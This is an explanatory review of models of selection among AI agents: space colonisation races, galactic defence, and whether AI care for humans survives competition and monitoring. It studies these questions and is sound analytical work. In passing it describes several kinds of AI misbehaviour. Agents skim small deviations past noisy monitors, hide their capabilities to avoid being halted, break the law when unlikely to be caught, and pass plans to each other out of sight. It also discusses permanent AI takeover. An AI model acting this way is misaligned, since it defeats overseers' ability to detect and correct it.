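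Beauty has a weaker connection with success. A gazelle is both well adapted and beautiful, but Carlsmith doesn't find missiles beautiful, however well they work. Even when two qualities often go together, selection that favours only one can produce it without the other. Heylighen gives the example of judging scientists by how many papers they publish, which leads to more papers of lower average quality.

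The agents might be varied, because no single strategy wins everywhere. In Carlsmith's example, a shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land. A growth-only world could therefore resemble a changing ecosystem more than endless copies of one machine. It would also have wars, and probably little kindness towards the weak. Carlsmith compares it to wild nature, which some people admire and others find terrible. Carlsmith still thinks people should not simply let unrestrained competition run, because it could plausibly end very badly.

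### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Experiments could test parts of both arguments. Researchers could let agents multiply, make them pay for their own computing, and see whether those that help weaker partners survive. They could also vary how well agents can inspect each other, to find out whether caring agents do better than agents that merely prove they will keep a bargain. These experiments would show which kinds of behaviour last, but not whether the agents felt anything, because researchers have no agreed test for consciousness.

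Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Suppose two unconscious agents, one that wants paper clips and one that wants staples, trade peacefully for a billion years. Someone who thinks the world goes well when agents get what they want could call this a success, while someone who thinks only conscious experience matters would say nothing good had happened.

People may also disagree about how much of the future has to go well. Suppose a billion happy agents keep their homes forever, while agents that pursue only growth take the rest of the galaxy. Bostrom would call this a disaster, because the happy agents could have used those resources for something worthwhile. Someone who cares mainly that a good society continues to exist might be satisfied. Bostrom also doubts that the happy agents could defend their homes in the long run.

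## Can agents with other aims keep up with agents that only want to grow?

Agents with other aims can probably keep up if they can postpone those aims until the expansion is over and then defend what they have gained. If they must spend part of their income on those aims along the way, even slightly slower growth will eventually leave them with a tiny share of the total.

### Waste that a deal can end, and a handicap that it can't

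Suppose one civilisation wants to fill the galaxies with happy minds and another wants to fill them with paper clips. Each burns half the matter in every galaxy it reaches to make its next probes slightly faster. Because both do it, neither gets ahead. If they agreed to stop, each would claim the same galaxies and have twice as much matter left to use. Carlsmith counts such a race as negative-sum competition and is fairly hopeful that it can be avoided, because nobody wants the waste and better technology may make promises easier to trust.

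A growth-only agent would refuse such a deal, because it has no other use for the matter. In Carlsmith's example, such an agent burns a galaxy to reach the next one about 1 per cent faster. A rival with other aims can either do the same, and lose what it wanted the galaxy for, or fall behind. An arms race has the same problem, since the growth-only agent will put all its resources into weapons. Holding back in the hope that it will do the same is futile, like cooperating with an agent that always defects.

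Carlsmith admits that the example is a bit of a cheat, because it gives the rival exactly the preference that rules out a deal. But an agent that values power only partly for its own sake might have a smaller version of the same advantage, so selection could gradually push a population towards growth-only agents.

### Copying the rival's strategy

The main argument that good values are no handicap comes from *The strategy-stealing assumption*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019). The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could mark any square and then use that strategy.

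Christiano applies a similar idea to power. Whatever strategy a misaligned AI uses to gain influence over the distant future, people with similar resources could use an equivalent one and gain about as much. Suppose the AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the rest. People could form 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI and an equivalent strategy. By symmetry, each group should expect as much influence as the AI, so people should end up with about 99 per cent of the total influence.

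Agents with other aims can plausibly keep up because energy, computing power and weapons are useful for almost any goal. An agent that wants paper clips and a civilisation that wants happy minds need the same mines and probes, and differ only in what they finally build. People don't even have to know yet what they want, as long as they gain influence they can use for any purpose later.

### What one percentage point does

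Suppose two groups start with equal wealth, and each can earn 10 per cent a period. The first reinvests everything. The second spends 1 per cent of its wealth each period on things it values, so it grows by 9 per cent. After *n* periods, the second group's share of the total is

1.09ⁿ / (1.09ⁿ + 1.10ⁿ)

The table shows this share and how it changes if expansion ends after 100 periods or if the second group spends nothing until the end.

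| Periods | Spends throughout | Expansion ends after 100 periods | Postpones its spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20** | 45% | 45% | 50% |
| **100** | 29% | 29% | 50% |
| **500** | 1% | 29% | 50% |

The second group still grows in absolute terms, to about 5,500 times its original wealth after 100 periods. Its falling share matters if both groups bid for the same things, or if the larger one can conquer the smaller.

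Postponing spending can be better even by the second group's own standards. If the group spends as it goes, it consumes about 600 times its original wealth over 100 periods and has 5,500 times its original wealth left. If it waits, it has about 13,800 times its original wealth to spend at the end.

But a group that discounts each later period by more than the 10 per cent return would rather spend now than wait, and living people need to eat long before the galaxies are full. If expansion never ended, there would also never be a good time to stop waiting, so the second group would only grow, just like its rival.

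Agents can't expand forever in the physical universe, because space itself is stretching and distant galaxies are receding too fast for any probe to catch. Anders Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, puts the limit at about 16 billion light years. The third column of the table still depends on the assumption that neither group can take what the other holds.

### Where a lasting handicap could come from

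Carlsmith lists several ways the strategy-stealing assumption might fail. The importance of each depends largely on whether the loss it causes grows with the agent's wealth.

Protecting fragile human bodies does only limited damage to a group's share of wealth if the cost stays fixed. Suppose the second group spends 1 per cent of its *original* wealth every period on keeping people alive and reinvests the rest. It starts out spending as much as before, but its share now settles at about 47 per cent instead of falling towards zero. The handicap is worse if the number of people grows with the group's wealth, or if an enemy can threaten them directly.

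Moral constraints could put an agent at a greater disadvantage, because they may apply to everything it does. An agent that refuses to lie, exploit or conquer can understand its rival's strategy and still be unwilling to copy it. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, warn that a country with legal protections for the environment or for digital minds could fall behind one without them, and might then lower its standards to keep up. Scruples can also help, since people prefer to deal with those they trust, and liberal societies have done well over the past century. Carlsmith thinks a century is too little evidence about which political systems are the most competitive.

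Value drift is a change in aims from one generation of agents to the next. An agent that cares what its successors want must check them, which is work that an agent content with any successor can skip. Computers can copy a file almost perfectly, so checking is easier for them than it would be for living things. But agents that learn may change their aims anyway, and forbidding them to learn would also handicap them. Supervision gets harder with distance too, since a colony 1,000 light years away has to wait 2,000 years for an answer from home.

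Some values may also be easier to spread than others. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to give anyone the equivalent of a large team of skilled lawyers, lobbyists and marketers, even to promote falsehoods. A growth-only agent that never reconsiders its goal would be at little risk from this. People who still want to work out what is good have to stay open to argument, which also leaves them open to manipulation. They could protect themselves by becoming more stubborn, but they would then ignore good arguments too.

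One of the replies to Carlsmith points out that a race to launch space probes would also penalise anyone who wanted to reflect first. If all probes fly at the same speed, a group that waits a year arrives a year late everywhere. Sandberg shows that over a billion light years, probes that are faster by just one part in a billion would make up that year. So a group can wait without falling behind if its engineers use the time to improve the probes, but not if it spends the year only on philosophy.

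Willingness to risk disaster can also be an advantage. Suppose agents A and B are equally strong. B values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. A also values its own victory at 3, but it values B's victory at 2 and the destruction of the world at 0. A moves first. It can surrender, pass, or launch an attack that wins 60 per cent of the time and otherwise destroys the world. If A passes, B gets the same three choices. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

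If A passed, B would attack, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is more than 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Passing is then worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A, while attacking is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders. A had the same weapon as B and moved first, but it lost because it cared what happened to the world afterwards. Christiano's symmetry argument doesn't cover this case, since it assumes that whatever one side loses, another gains. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly point out that blackmail favours callous groups, because a group that values many lives can't credibly threaten to destroy them.

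### Hanson's race for the stars

The best-known model of growth-only behaviour is the work of the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, wanted to predict what alien colonisation would look like. In the model, a "seed" lands at an "oasis" such as a star, grows into a colony, and sends out more seeds. The expected number of seeds that a colony delivers to the next region is

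*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*)

where *R* is the colony's resources when it launches, *C* is the cost of a seed, and *A* is the number of seeds that must leave for one to survive the trip. *R* rises the longer the colony waits. At the front, where every oasis is still empty, each surviving seed founds a colony.

Suppose one in 100 seeds survives. A colony that waits until it can build 1,000 seeds will have ten successors, while one that launches as soon as it can build 100 will have only one. But if resources double every ten years, the second colony launches about 33 years sooner. Its descendants gain another 33 years at every stop, and eventually only they are at the front. Hanson finds that a colony at the front has just one successor on average, and nearly everything it produces goes into seeds that die on the way.

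Colonists who fall behind still hurry after the front instead of building anything lasting, provided they keep their ancestors' preferences. Hanson compares this to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. The colonists use up anything that supports fast growth, but they could leave starlight and the matter inside stars, which might take too long to exploit. A great deal may therefore remain for more patient settlers who arrive later. Hanson says that perhaps the model's most serious omission is slower waves of colonists with different preferences. A second wave travelling at 79 per cent of the first one's speed would still reach about half the volume, because 0.79³ is roughly 0.49.

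These results rest on the strong assumptions that nobody enforces property rights in empty oases and that whoever lands first keeps the oasis, regardless of differences in the resources needed to defend it. They also assume that colonists have different values, or can change their values, and are free to act on them, and that the race lasts long enough for selection to determine who is at the front. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the mix of "personalities" among future colonists depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. The wildfire occurs if they hardly coordinate at all.

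### How much is a little more speed worth?

Sandberg doubts that there would be so many generations. Hanson describes seeds that make many fairly short hops, but probes could fly straight from one galaxy to another, which would give selection far fewer chances to work.

Extra speed also takes more and more resources. By Sandberg's figures, a civilisation that turns half its resources into probes and the other half into energy can launch them at about 87 per cent of the speed of light. To reach 99.5 per cent, it has to use nine tenths of its resources as energy, so its probes are 15 per cent faster but there are only a fifth as many. Dust and radiation also set a speed limit that more energy can't overcome. Once every competitor's probes travel at that limit, a growth-only agent gains nothing by using more energy.

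Before then, small differences could still decide the race. Suppose two civilisations start 10 light years apart, and the second one's probes are 1 per cent slower. Even if those probes head directly away from the first civilisation, they stay ahead for only about 990 light years. But caring about something other than growth needn't slow a probe nearly that much. The probe must already carry plans for mines, factories and more probes, so an instruction to build something worthwhile at the end adds almost no weight. If that instruction slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, the rival would need about 10 trillion light years to catch up, hundreds of times further than any probe can go.

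By Christiano's argument, people with 99 per cent of the resources would have about 99 per cent of the influence. In Sandberg's analysis, a group with just 51 per cent might win everything. If two groups start together and can see each other's plans, the one with more resources can send equally heavy probes to all the same places slightly faster, and so claim them all.

A weaker group's best hope is surprise. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 per cent of a solar system's resources heads straight for a target 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. Its rival would take 361 years by the direct route, but can arrive after 214 if it first gathers matter from nearby stars. To arrive first, it must gather for between 7 and 40 years. The stronger group could have done the same, so strategy-stealing would have prevented its loss.

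Sandberg concludes that racing would not by itself waste a large share of the universe, but warns that later conflicts could still cause enormous waste if groups leave without good ground rules, because groups that travel far enough apart can no longer enforce any agreement.

### Can a settler keep what it has taken?

An agent that falls behind can accept a smaller share if it can keep that share. MacAskill and Moorhouse think star systems favour the defender. Attackers must cross huge distances for little gain, and a defender could surround its system with dust, which would destroy anything arriving at close to the speed of light. They know of no standard treatment of the question, and they note that popular fiction tends to favour whoever strikes first.

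Millidge has since studied the question in more detail. Rob Wiblin (2026), of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, sets out the analysis for a war between two neighbouring galaxies 2.5 million light years apart, each under the control of one civilisation with the best technology that known physics allows. The attacker has three kinds of weapon:

- Lasers give no warning, and if a whole galaxy's lasers could fire together, they might destroy a planet in about a thousandth of a second. But the attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Anything that moves unpredictably will be somewhere else.
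- Projectiles can steer towards a moving target. At 90 per cent of the speed of light, they also give the defender more than 250,000 years of warning if it sees the launch, and a small sideways push is enough to make them miss.
- Invasion ships have to stop when they arrive. As Millidge explains in a passage quoted in *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), they must carry their own braking fuel, which makes them much harder to accelerate in the first place.

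That fuel is heavy. By Sandberg's formula, a ship braking from 87 per cent of the speed of light to a stop must start with 3.7 times the mass of its cargo if it has a perfect engine, and about 64,000 times if it has a fusion engine.

In Millidge's scenario, the defender scatters its people among billions of moving habitats, so that attacking them is "like trying to punch holes in a fog". Conquest would then use up more resources than it could gain, and whoever settled a galaxy first would keep it. Sandberg reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason, which is that a defender about to lose could destroy its own resources and leave the invader with nothing. That threat may be less believable from a civilisation that cares about the people living in the territory under attack.

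One reply to Carlsmith puts the chance that defence wins at about 80 per cent, and estimates that letting growth-only agents compete freely would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value. Both figures are one person's guesses. The second seems to be based on the assumption that everything is lost if attack wins and almost nothing if defence wins. But a strong defence would also protect the growth-only agents in whatever galaxies they reached first, so the loss could be well above 20 per cent if those agents were numerous or quick at the start.

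The same commenter says that the most efficient structures in space may be too big to dodge attacks, so a civilisation that defends itself by scattering may have to give up part of what its resources could produce. Wiblin agrees that mobile habitats would use energy somewhat less efficiently than fixed structures around stars.

Another danger is vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which space drops into a lower-energy state and the change spreads at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything in its path. If agents could set it off, one with very few resources could ruin everyone, however well defended. The source of the 80 per cent estimate puts the chance that this is possible at perhaps 40 per cent.

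The case for defence also applies only to civilisations that have already spread out. Humanity lives on one planet, whose position an enemy could predict far in advance. Over shorter distances, attackers may even have the advantage. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that advances in weapons, in moving and supplying spacecraft, and in tracking objects now favour the attacker. A contest between AI agents could therefore end before any of them had spread far enough for distance to protect them. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that the first country or company to seize the solar system's resources could come to dominate all the others without attacking anyone.

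## Can care for humans survive selection among AI agents?

Care for humans can survive selection, but in the formal models built so far it lasts only if something penalises agents that abandon it. An agent can't use the resources it gives to people to make more agents, and it can't safely put off giving until expansion is over, because people need to eat in the meantime. The models differ mainly in whether buyers in a market, other agents, or monitors impose the penalty.

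### The informal argument

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) sets out the worry with little mathematics. Natural selection needs only three conditions, which Hendrycks takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI agents could meet all three, because companies adapt AI models to different jobs, build new models from old ones and drop those that perform badly.

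Hendrycks expects selection to favour selfish agents, meaning agents that spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law when it expects to get away with it. It will sometimes earn more, and other companies will copy it.

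Cooperation also evolves, but Hendrycks argues that the usual reasons for it would lead AIs to cooperate with each other but not with people. Animals return favours to partners that can help them, but humans may eventually have little to offer AIs. Animals also help their relatives, and AI agents have far more in common with one another than with us. Cooperative groups can beat uncooperative ones, but a group of AIs might do better still without slow human members.

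In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that the argument is not compelling as it stands, because evolution can be more or less Darwinian. People currently decide which AI models to train and copy, which is closer to breeding dogs than to the blind selection that produced wolves. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* discusses a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control how AIs reproduce, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control.

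That distinction comes from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who are more worried than Boudry. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they note that both sides consider uncontrolled AI evolution a serious threat but disagree about how close it is. Such evolution could also be fast because, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research explains, AI agents could pass on what they have learned and improve themselves by design, without waiting for lucky mutations. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators need a reproducible way to tell when an AI system's ability to evolve is great enough to require controls.

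### Machines that build machines

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, built an economic model of this worry. Machines use electricity to produce either new machines or consumer goods for people. To keep the number of machines steady, each must replace itself with one copy, and everything else it makes can go to people. Each machine's software determines how many copies the machine makes before switching to consumer goods, and the software installs itself on every copy. Humans own the firms and decide how much electricity each machine gets.

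Suppose each machine gets enough electricity to produce 3 units of output, and makes one copy of itself and 2 units of goods. A software error then creates a machine that makes 1.01 copies of itself and 1.99 units of goods. Whether the new machine's descendants take over depends on what buyers can find out about it.

If buyers understand the software perfectly, they can refuse to pay for copies of the faulty machine. Its owner then gains nothing from the extra copies and gives the machine less electricity, so it doesn't spread. If buyers can't tell the machines apart, the faulty one gets the same price and the same electricity as the others, and its descendants multiply by 1.01 each generation. A machine that makes even more copies spreads faster. The only stable outcome is that machines make only machines and people get no goods.

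More surprisingly, nearly perfect monitoring leads to the same stable outcome. Suppose buyers see a count of the copies each machine made, with an error of up to 0.1 in either direction, and larger errors are steadily less likely. A normal machine makes one copy, so its count falls between 0.9 and 1.1, and only a count above 1.1 proves that a machine is faulty. If a machine makes 1.01 copies, its count exceeds 1.1 just 0.5 per cent of the time. Even if buyers destroy all its copies whenever they catch it, it leaves 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, descendants on average and continues to spread.

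A machine that made 1.05 copies would exceed the limit 12.5 per cent of the time, and the same punishment would wipe out its line. Monitoring therefore removes large deviations but allows small ones to survive. With better monitoring, the surviving deviations are smaller, but they still exist.

This depends on large errors being rare. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would 5 per cent of the time catch the machine that makes 1.01 copies, and destroying those copies would be enough to stop it. The model also assumes nobody can rewrite the software, although real developers can retrain or replace an AI that disappoints them. But it gives humans the advantage of being able to unplug any machine they like, and they still end up with nothing because they can't tell which machines to unplug.

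### A farming game

Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, assumes that people have lost control altogether and asks whether AI agents could police one another. In the paper's game, half the agents grow barley and half grow hops. Each barley farmer meets a random hops farmer, and they can brew beer only if both agree to trade. Each farmer then decides how much of its beer to send to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Some farms die in every round, and new ones replace them. Each existing farmer's chance of winning a new farm is proportional to its investment, and the new farm inherits its winner's principles.

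A selfish farmer invests all its beer, which makes it a growth-only agent. A farmer that sends half its beer to humans gets nothing from them in return and can invest only half as much, so if everyone trades with everyone, it wins half as many new farms.

This makes care for humans harder to sustain than cooperation within a human society. The practice of punishing cheats can spread among people because it makes their group stronger, even if it leaves the punishers worse off. Beer sent to humans doesn't strengthen any group of agents. A population in which everybody obeys the norm expands more slowly than a selfish one.

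Farmers that share can protect the norm by refusing to trade with those that don't. Nobody can brew alone, and each farmer sees its partner's principles before deciding whether to trade.

### Why simple rules unravel

The simplest caring type is an altruist, which shares with humans and trades with anyone. Selfish farmers soon replace it because they get just as much beer and invest more of it.

An altruistic enforcer shares too, but refuses to trade with partners that don't. Among enforcers, a lone selfish farmer gets no beer and can't expand. But when there are no selfish farmers, altruists do as well as enforcers, since both accept every partner they meet. Altruists can therefore become common by chance, as unconditional cooperators can among tit-for-tat players. Selfish farmers can then return, because altruists will trade with them.

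Enforcers could add a second rule, to refuse to trade with anyone who would trade with a farmer that doesn't share. This keeps altruists out, but nobody checks whether farmers follow the second rule, so they can drop it without penalty. A third rule could enforce the second, but then nobody would check the third. Chassang proves that no finite series of such rules is evolutionarily stable while humans still receive something, because farmers can always drop the last rule without penalty. But a population of purely selfish farmers is stable.

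A norm enforcer avoids this by sharing with humans and refusing to trade with any agent that lacks any of its rules, including this rule about refusal. A farmer that weakens its principles in any way therefore loses all its trade with norm enforcers.

Suppose norm enforcers send half their beer to humans, and 20 per cent of the population is selfish. A norm enforcer finds an acceptable partner 80 per cent of the time and invests half of what it makes, so it invests 0.4 on average. A selfish farmer can trade only with other selfish farmers, so it invests 0.2 on average, and the selfish share of the population shrinks. If 40 per cent of the population is selfish, norm enforcers average 0.3 and selfish farmers 0.4, so the selfish share grows.

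Norm enforcers and selfish farmers do equally well when selfish farmers make up one third of the population. In general, norm enforcers can repel an invasion if selfish farmers make up less than (1 − *s*)/(2 − *s*) of the population, where *s* is the share of beer that norm enforcers send to humans. A more generous norm is therefore easier to overturn. If norm enforcers gave away 80 per cent of their beer, an invasion of just over one sixth of the population would be enough to overturn the norm.

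### When mutations keep coming

Evolutionary stability concerns a single small invasion, with unlimited time for the population to recover. If agents' principles keep changing, more invasions may arrive before the population has recovered from the last one. Stochastic stability is a test for this situation. In a finite population where agents keep changing type at random with some small probability, it measures the share of time the population spends in each state over the long run. A state is stochastically stable if its share does not also approach zero as the probability of a change approaches zero.

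Norm enforcers do badly on this test. If norm enforcers and selfish farmers are equally likely to turn into each other, a population of *N* farms consists of norm enforcers at most (1 − *s*)^(*N* − 1) of the time. This bound shrinks towards zero as *N* grows.

With ten farms and half the beer going to humans, one selfish newcomer has a 2.6 per cent chance of taking over a population of norm enforcers, while one norm enforcer has a 0.005 per cent chance of taking over a population of selfish farmers. The norm enforcer's chance is lower because norm enforcers do better than selfish farmers only when they make up more than two thirds of the population, whereas selfish farmers need to exceed only one third. The population therefore spends about 0.2 per cent of its time in the state where humans are cared for.

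However, this result may take an extremely long time to appear. With 100 farms, a lone selfish newcomer's chance of taking over falls to about one in 270 quadrillion, so if new types appeared one at a time, norm enforcers could last far longer than anyone would need them to. They are in much more danger when so many agents change at once that selfish farmers exceed one third of the population before selection can remove them.

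Chassang also thinks it is too optimistic to assume that agents lose and regain a principle about caring for humans at equal rates. There are many ways to weaken such a principle and few ways to restore it exactly once it is gone. However, language models are trained on a lot of text about charity and business ethics, so they may sometimes reintroduce the idea on their own.

### Enforcers that relax the norm

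Norm enforcers lose in the long run partly because they keep giving beer away and turning down trades even when they are losing. Chassang's pragmatic enforcers, by contrast, follow the norm only when enough others do.

In one version, when pragmatic enforcers make up less than half the population, they trade with everyone and send nothing to humans. Above half, they refuse to trade with any other type. They start sharing with humans at 85 per cent of the population and reach the full rate, half their beer, at 95 per cent. The table compares how much each type invests on average when it competes with selfish farmers.

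| Enforcers' share of the population | Norm enforcer | Its selfish rival | Pragmatic enforcer | Its selfish rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **30%** | 0.15 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **60%** | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| **90%** | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.10 |

A pragmatic enforcer never invests less than its selfish rival. Chassang proves that if these are the only two types, the thresholds are suitable and changes are rare, the population consists entirely of pragmatic enforcers at least half the time. For ten farms with the thresholds above, the figure is about 99 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent for norm enforcers.

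Pragmatic enforcers survive much as a group does when it postpones its spending until it can spend safely. But the delay harms people, who get nothing whenever pragmatic enforcers fall below 85 per cent of the population. A single long spell below that level could starve people before sharing resumed. An outsider also can't tell a pragmatic enforcer in the minority from a selfish farmer by watching it, since they behave identically.

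### A hundred farms run by language models

Chassang tested these ideas by having OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna make the decisions on 100 farms for 100 rounds. Each farm had a constitution, a list of at most ten short principles that was also its only memory. Seeds of different colours gave different yields, so farmers had good reason to use some of that space for notes on them. New farms replaced 40 old ones in every round. The model rewrote one principle from scratch on about a quarter of the farms, then revised every constitution at the end of the round.

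All the farms in a run started with the same constitution, and Chassang did ten runs with each of four:

- Altruists had to send at least half their beer to humans.
- Altruistic enforcers also refused partners that didn't commit to sending at least 40 per cent.
- Norm enforcers also refused partners that weren't selective about whom they traded with.
- Pragmatic enforcers sent half if their partner was committed to sharing and 30 per cent if it wasn't. They relaxed their trading rules when humans had received less than 40 per cent of all beer in the previous round.

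The table gives averages for whole runs. Alignment is the share of beer that went to humans.

| Starting constitution | Alignment | Beer sent to humans | Beer produced | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Altruist** | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| **Altruistic enforcer** | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| **Norm enforcer** | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| **Pragmatic enforcer** | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

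Norm enforcers gave humans a larger share than altruistic enforcers did, but they refused so many trades that humans got almost the same amount of beer from both. Pragmatic enforcers refused just as many trades as norm enforcers but sent humans about a quarter more beer than either group. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty.

Alignment declined under all four constitutions. Under the first three, it had fallen to about 6 per cent by the last 20 rounds. Most farms changed gradually. Their promises to humans grew weaker or more conditional, or were replaced by advice about growth and seeds. Late in the runs, farmers were still refusing trades, which was supposed to protect sharing with humans, but they were sending very little to humans themselves.

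It is hard to say how much of this decline selection caused. Repeated rewriting could have weakened the promises by itself, and Chassang reports no comparison runs in which farms spread at random. The rates of death and rewriting were also set high to speed up evolution and save money, so the runs don't show how quickly alignment would decline in practice.

The results with other language models support pragmatic enforcement more clearly than norm enforcement. Ten runs of each constitution with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, gave the same ranking, from 16.9 per cent alignment for altruists to 34.4 per cent for pragmatic enforcers. Chassang also tried two ways of rewriting principles with GPT-5 mini, running each constitution once. Pragmatic enforcers came first both times, but in one version norm enforcers scored 26.0 per cent, below altruistic enforcers at 28.5 per cent.

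### When people have less and less to offer

Chassang's humans start with nothing to trade. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) studies how people might reach that point. Mutualism is a relationship that leaves each side better off than it would be without the other. Some people hope humans and AI will always need each other, so that the relationship stays good for both even if the AI doesn't care about humans.

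In Mohseni's model, people and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. The AI makes resources more productive, so people need only some of them, say a third, to live as well as they did before AI. Suppose the AI could produce half as much without human help as with it. It could then give people up to half the resources in return for their cooperation without ending up worse off, so a share between a third and a half would suit both sides. If it could produce 80 per cent as much alone, it would give up no more than 20 per cent of the resources, which is less than the third people need.

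More generally, if the AI doesn't care about people and can produce a fraction *θ* of its output alone, it will give at most the remaining 1 − *θ* in return for their help. Greater capability changes this limit only if it also makes the AI more independent.

People may get less than the limit, even from an AI that needs them. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, and if they did, people might lose land or energy to an AI that outbids them. A peaceful deal can therefore leave people worse off than they were before AI. People could get better terms by threatening to damage the AI, but the damage they can do may become trivial compared with what it produces.

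Rivalry among AIs helps people only while the AIs need them. If several AIs bid for human help, they push the human share up to 1 − *θ* but no higher. Once people add just 10 per cent to an AI's output, they can get at most 10 per cent of the resources, however many AIs are bidding. Rivalry among people lowers their share. If several groups can supply the same thing, the AI buys from whoever asks for least, and each group gets only what it would have had without a deal.

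### How much care is enough?

After people lose their bargaining power, their welfare depends on whether the AI cares about them. Mohseni's AI gives human welfare a weight *α* and its own goal a weight 1 − *α*. If it no longer needs people at all, they stay better off than before AI only if

*α* > *κx* / (*κx* + *b*)

where *κ* is the AI's output per unit of resources, *x* is the share people need, and *b* is their welfare before AI. With *x* at one third and *b* at 0.63, this minimum is 0.84 when *κ* is 10 and 0.98 when *κ* is 100. The more the AI can do with a resource, the more it must care about people to leave it to them.

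These numbers depend on the units for measuring welfare, so the trend is more informative than the exact values. The trend also assumes that the AI's goal is insatiable. Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of settings and found that 42 per cent required a weight of at least 0.9 when the AI's goal grew with its capability, while none did when the goal did not grow. An AI with modest aims could therefore be safe to live with even if its care for people were far from perfect.

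Selection makes the requirement harder to meet. Suppose caring AIs leave 20 per cent of their resources to people, uncaring AIs leave nothing, and each type grows in proportion to what it keeps. If monitors catch half the uncaring AIs and confiscate 30 per cent of their resources, uncaring AIs lose 15 per cent on average. That is less than the 20 per cent caring AIs leave to people, so the uncaring AIs spread. If monitors instead confiscate 80 per cent from those they catch, the average loss is 40 per cent and the uncaring AIs die out.

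Suppose the monitors are AIs from the same population, and only the caring ones do their job. The average loss then falls as uncaring AIs become more common. In this example, the loss drops below 20 per cent once uncaring AIs make up more than half the population, and they then take over. Norm enforcers have the same weakness because they also rely on caring agents staying numerous.

One very caring AI doesn't solve the problem. If several AIs care about people to different degrees, each would prefer that another AI support people. The most caring AI does so first and therefore grows most slowly. If at least one AI with resources cares too little, the share of resources that goes to people eventually falls to or below the minimum they need to live as well as they did before AI.

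Mohseni illustrates the effect of selection with a case in which AI capability rises a thousandfold, and the AIs also become more independent and better at bargaining. At first, four fifths of the AIs are almost perfectly aligned. If the mix of AIs never changes, people become worse off on average than they were before AI once capability has risen about 180-fold. With slow selection this happens at about 110-fold, with medium selection at 30-fold and with fast selection at 7-fold. If none of the AIs had cared about people at all, this would have happened at about 6-fold, so fast selection cancels nearly all the benefit of starting with caring AIs. In this case, monitoring also gets worse as capability rises, and the benefits last longer if it doesn't.

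### How realistic are the assumptions?

All three models need some way to identify uncaring agents. Chassang's makes this easiest because every farmer can see its partner's actual principles. Real agents may not follow the principles they publish. Chassang notes that Anthropic has described Claude's constitution in detail, but that outsiders would find it hard to check whether Claude applies it to every decision, and that checking might expose trade secrets.

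Agents could judge partners by their past behaviour instead, as Chassang suggests. But Ely and Szentes's buyers, who similarly look at a noisy record of what each machine produced, still miss small deviations. In the farming game, a farmer that sent humans 49 per cent of its beer instead of 50 might also escape notice, and so might a descendant that sent 48.

Enforcement by trading partners also works only if production stays decentralised. In the farming game, refusing to trade is a serious punishment because a barley farmer can't brew without hops. A company that owned both kinds of farm could ignore others' refusal to trade. Chassang accepts that agents can't police each other if a few large producers do everything themselves. Having only a few companies supply the underlying language models matters less, as long as many separate agents use them and still depend on one another.

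In the models, agents also spread by making complete copies of themselves, including their principles. Chassang thinks ideas may spread more easily than agents do, and points to a 2026 hacking incident in which agents passed plans to one another through a shared message board. If so, an agent could lose its concern for humans without being replaced, and refusing to trade with its descendants would come too late.

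Finally, Chassang assumes that people choose the agents' first constitutions and have no influence afterwards. This is too pessimistic while developers decide which models to keep. In Mohseni's model, a developer that retires an uncaring AI imposes a penalty just as a monitor does. But developers can select only for what they can see, and Hendrycks points out that an AI that merely appears useful may spread as well as one that is. Mohseni adds that if people halt any AI they find to be highly capable, capable AIs have a reason to hide their abilities, whether or not they care about humans.

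## Would a world of many agents stay that way?

A world of many agents could last for a long time, but a single power taking over once might end it permanently. The cycles described so far continue only while rivals remain. Most ways for agents to police one another, such as refusing to trade with those that neglect humans, also work only while rivals remain.

### How a small risk adds up

Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance each year that one power takes over for good. The chance of this happening within *n* years is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 10 per cent after 100 years, 63 per cent after 1,000 and more than 99.99 per cent after 10,000.

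This depends on the takeover being permanent. If the yearly chance of a takeover were 0.1 per cent and the yearly chance of a single power breaking up were 1 per cent, the world would be under one power only about 9 per cent of the time (0.1/(0.1 + 1)), and rivalry would keep returning. Past empires broke up, but an AI ruler might last longer, because it need not die and its officials could be copies of itself. *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay from the research group Forethought, lists a global concentration of power and institutions enforced by AI among the events whose effects could be extremely persistent.

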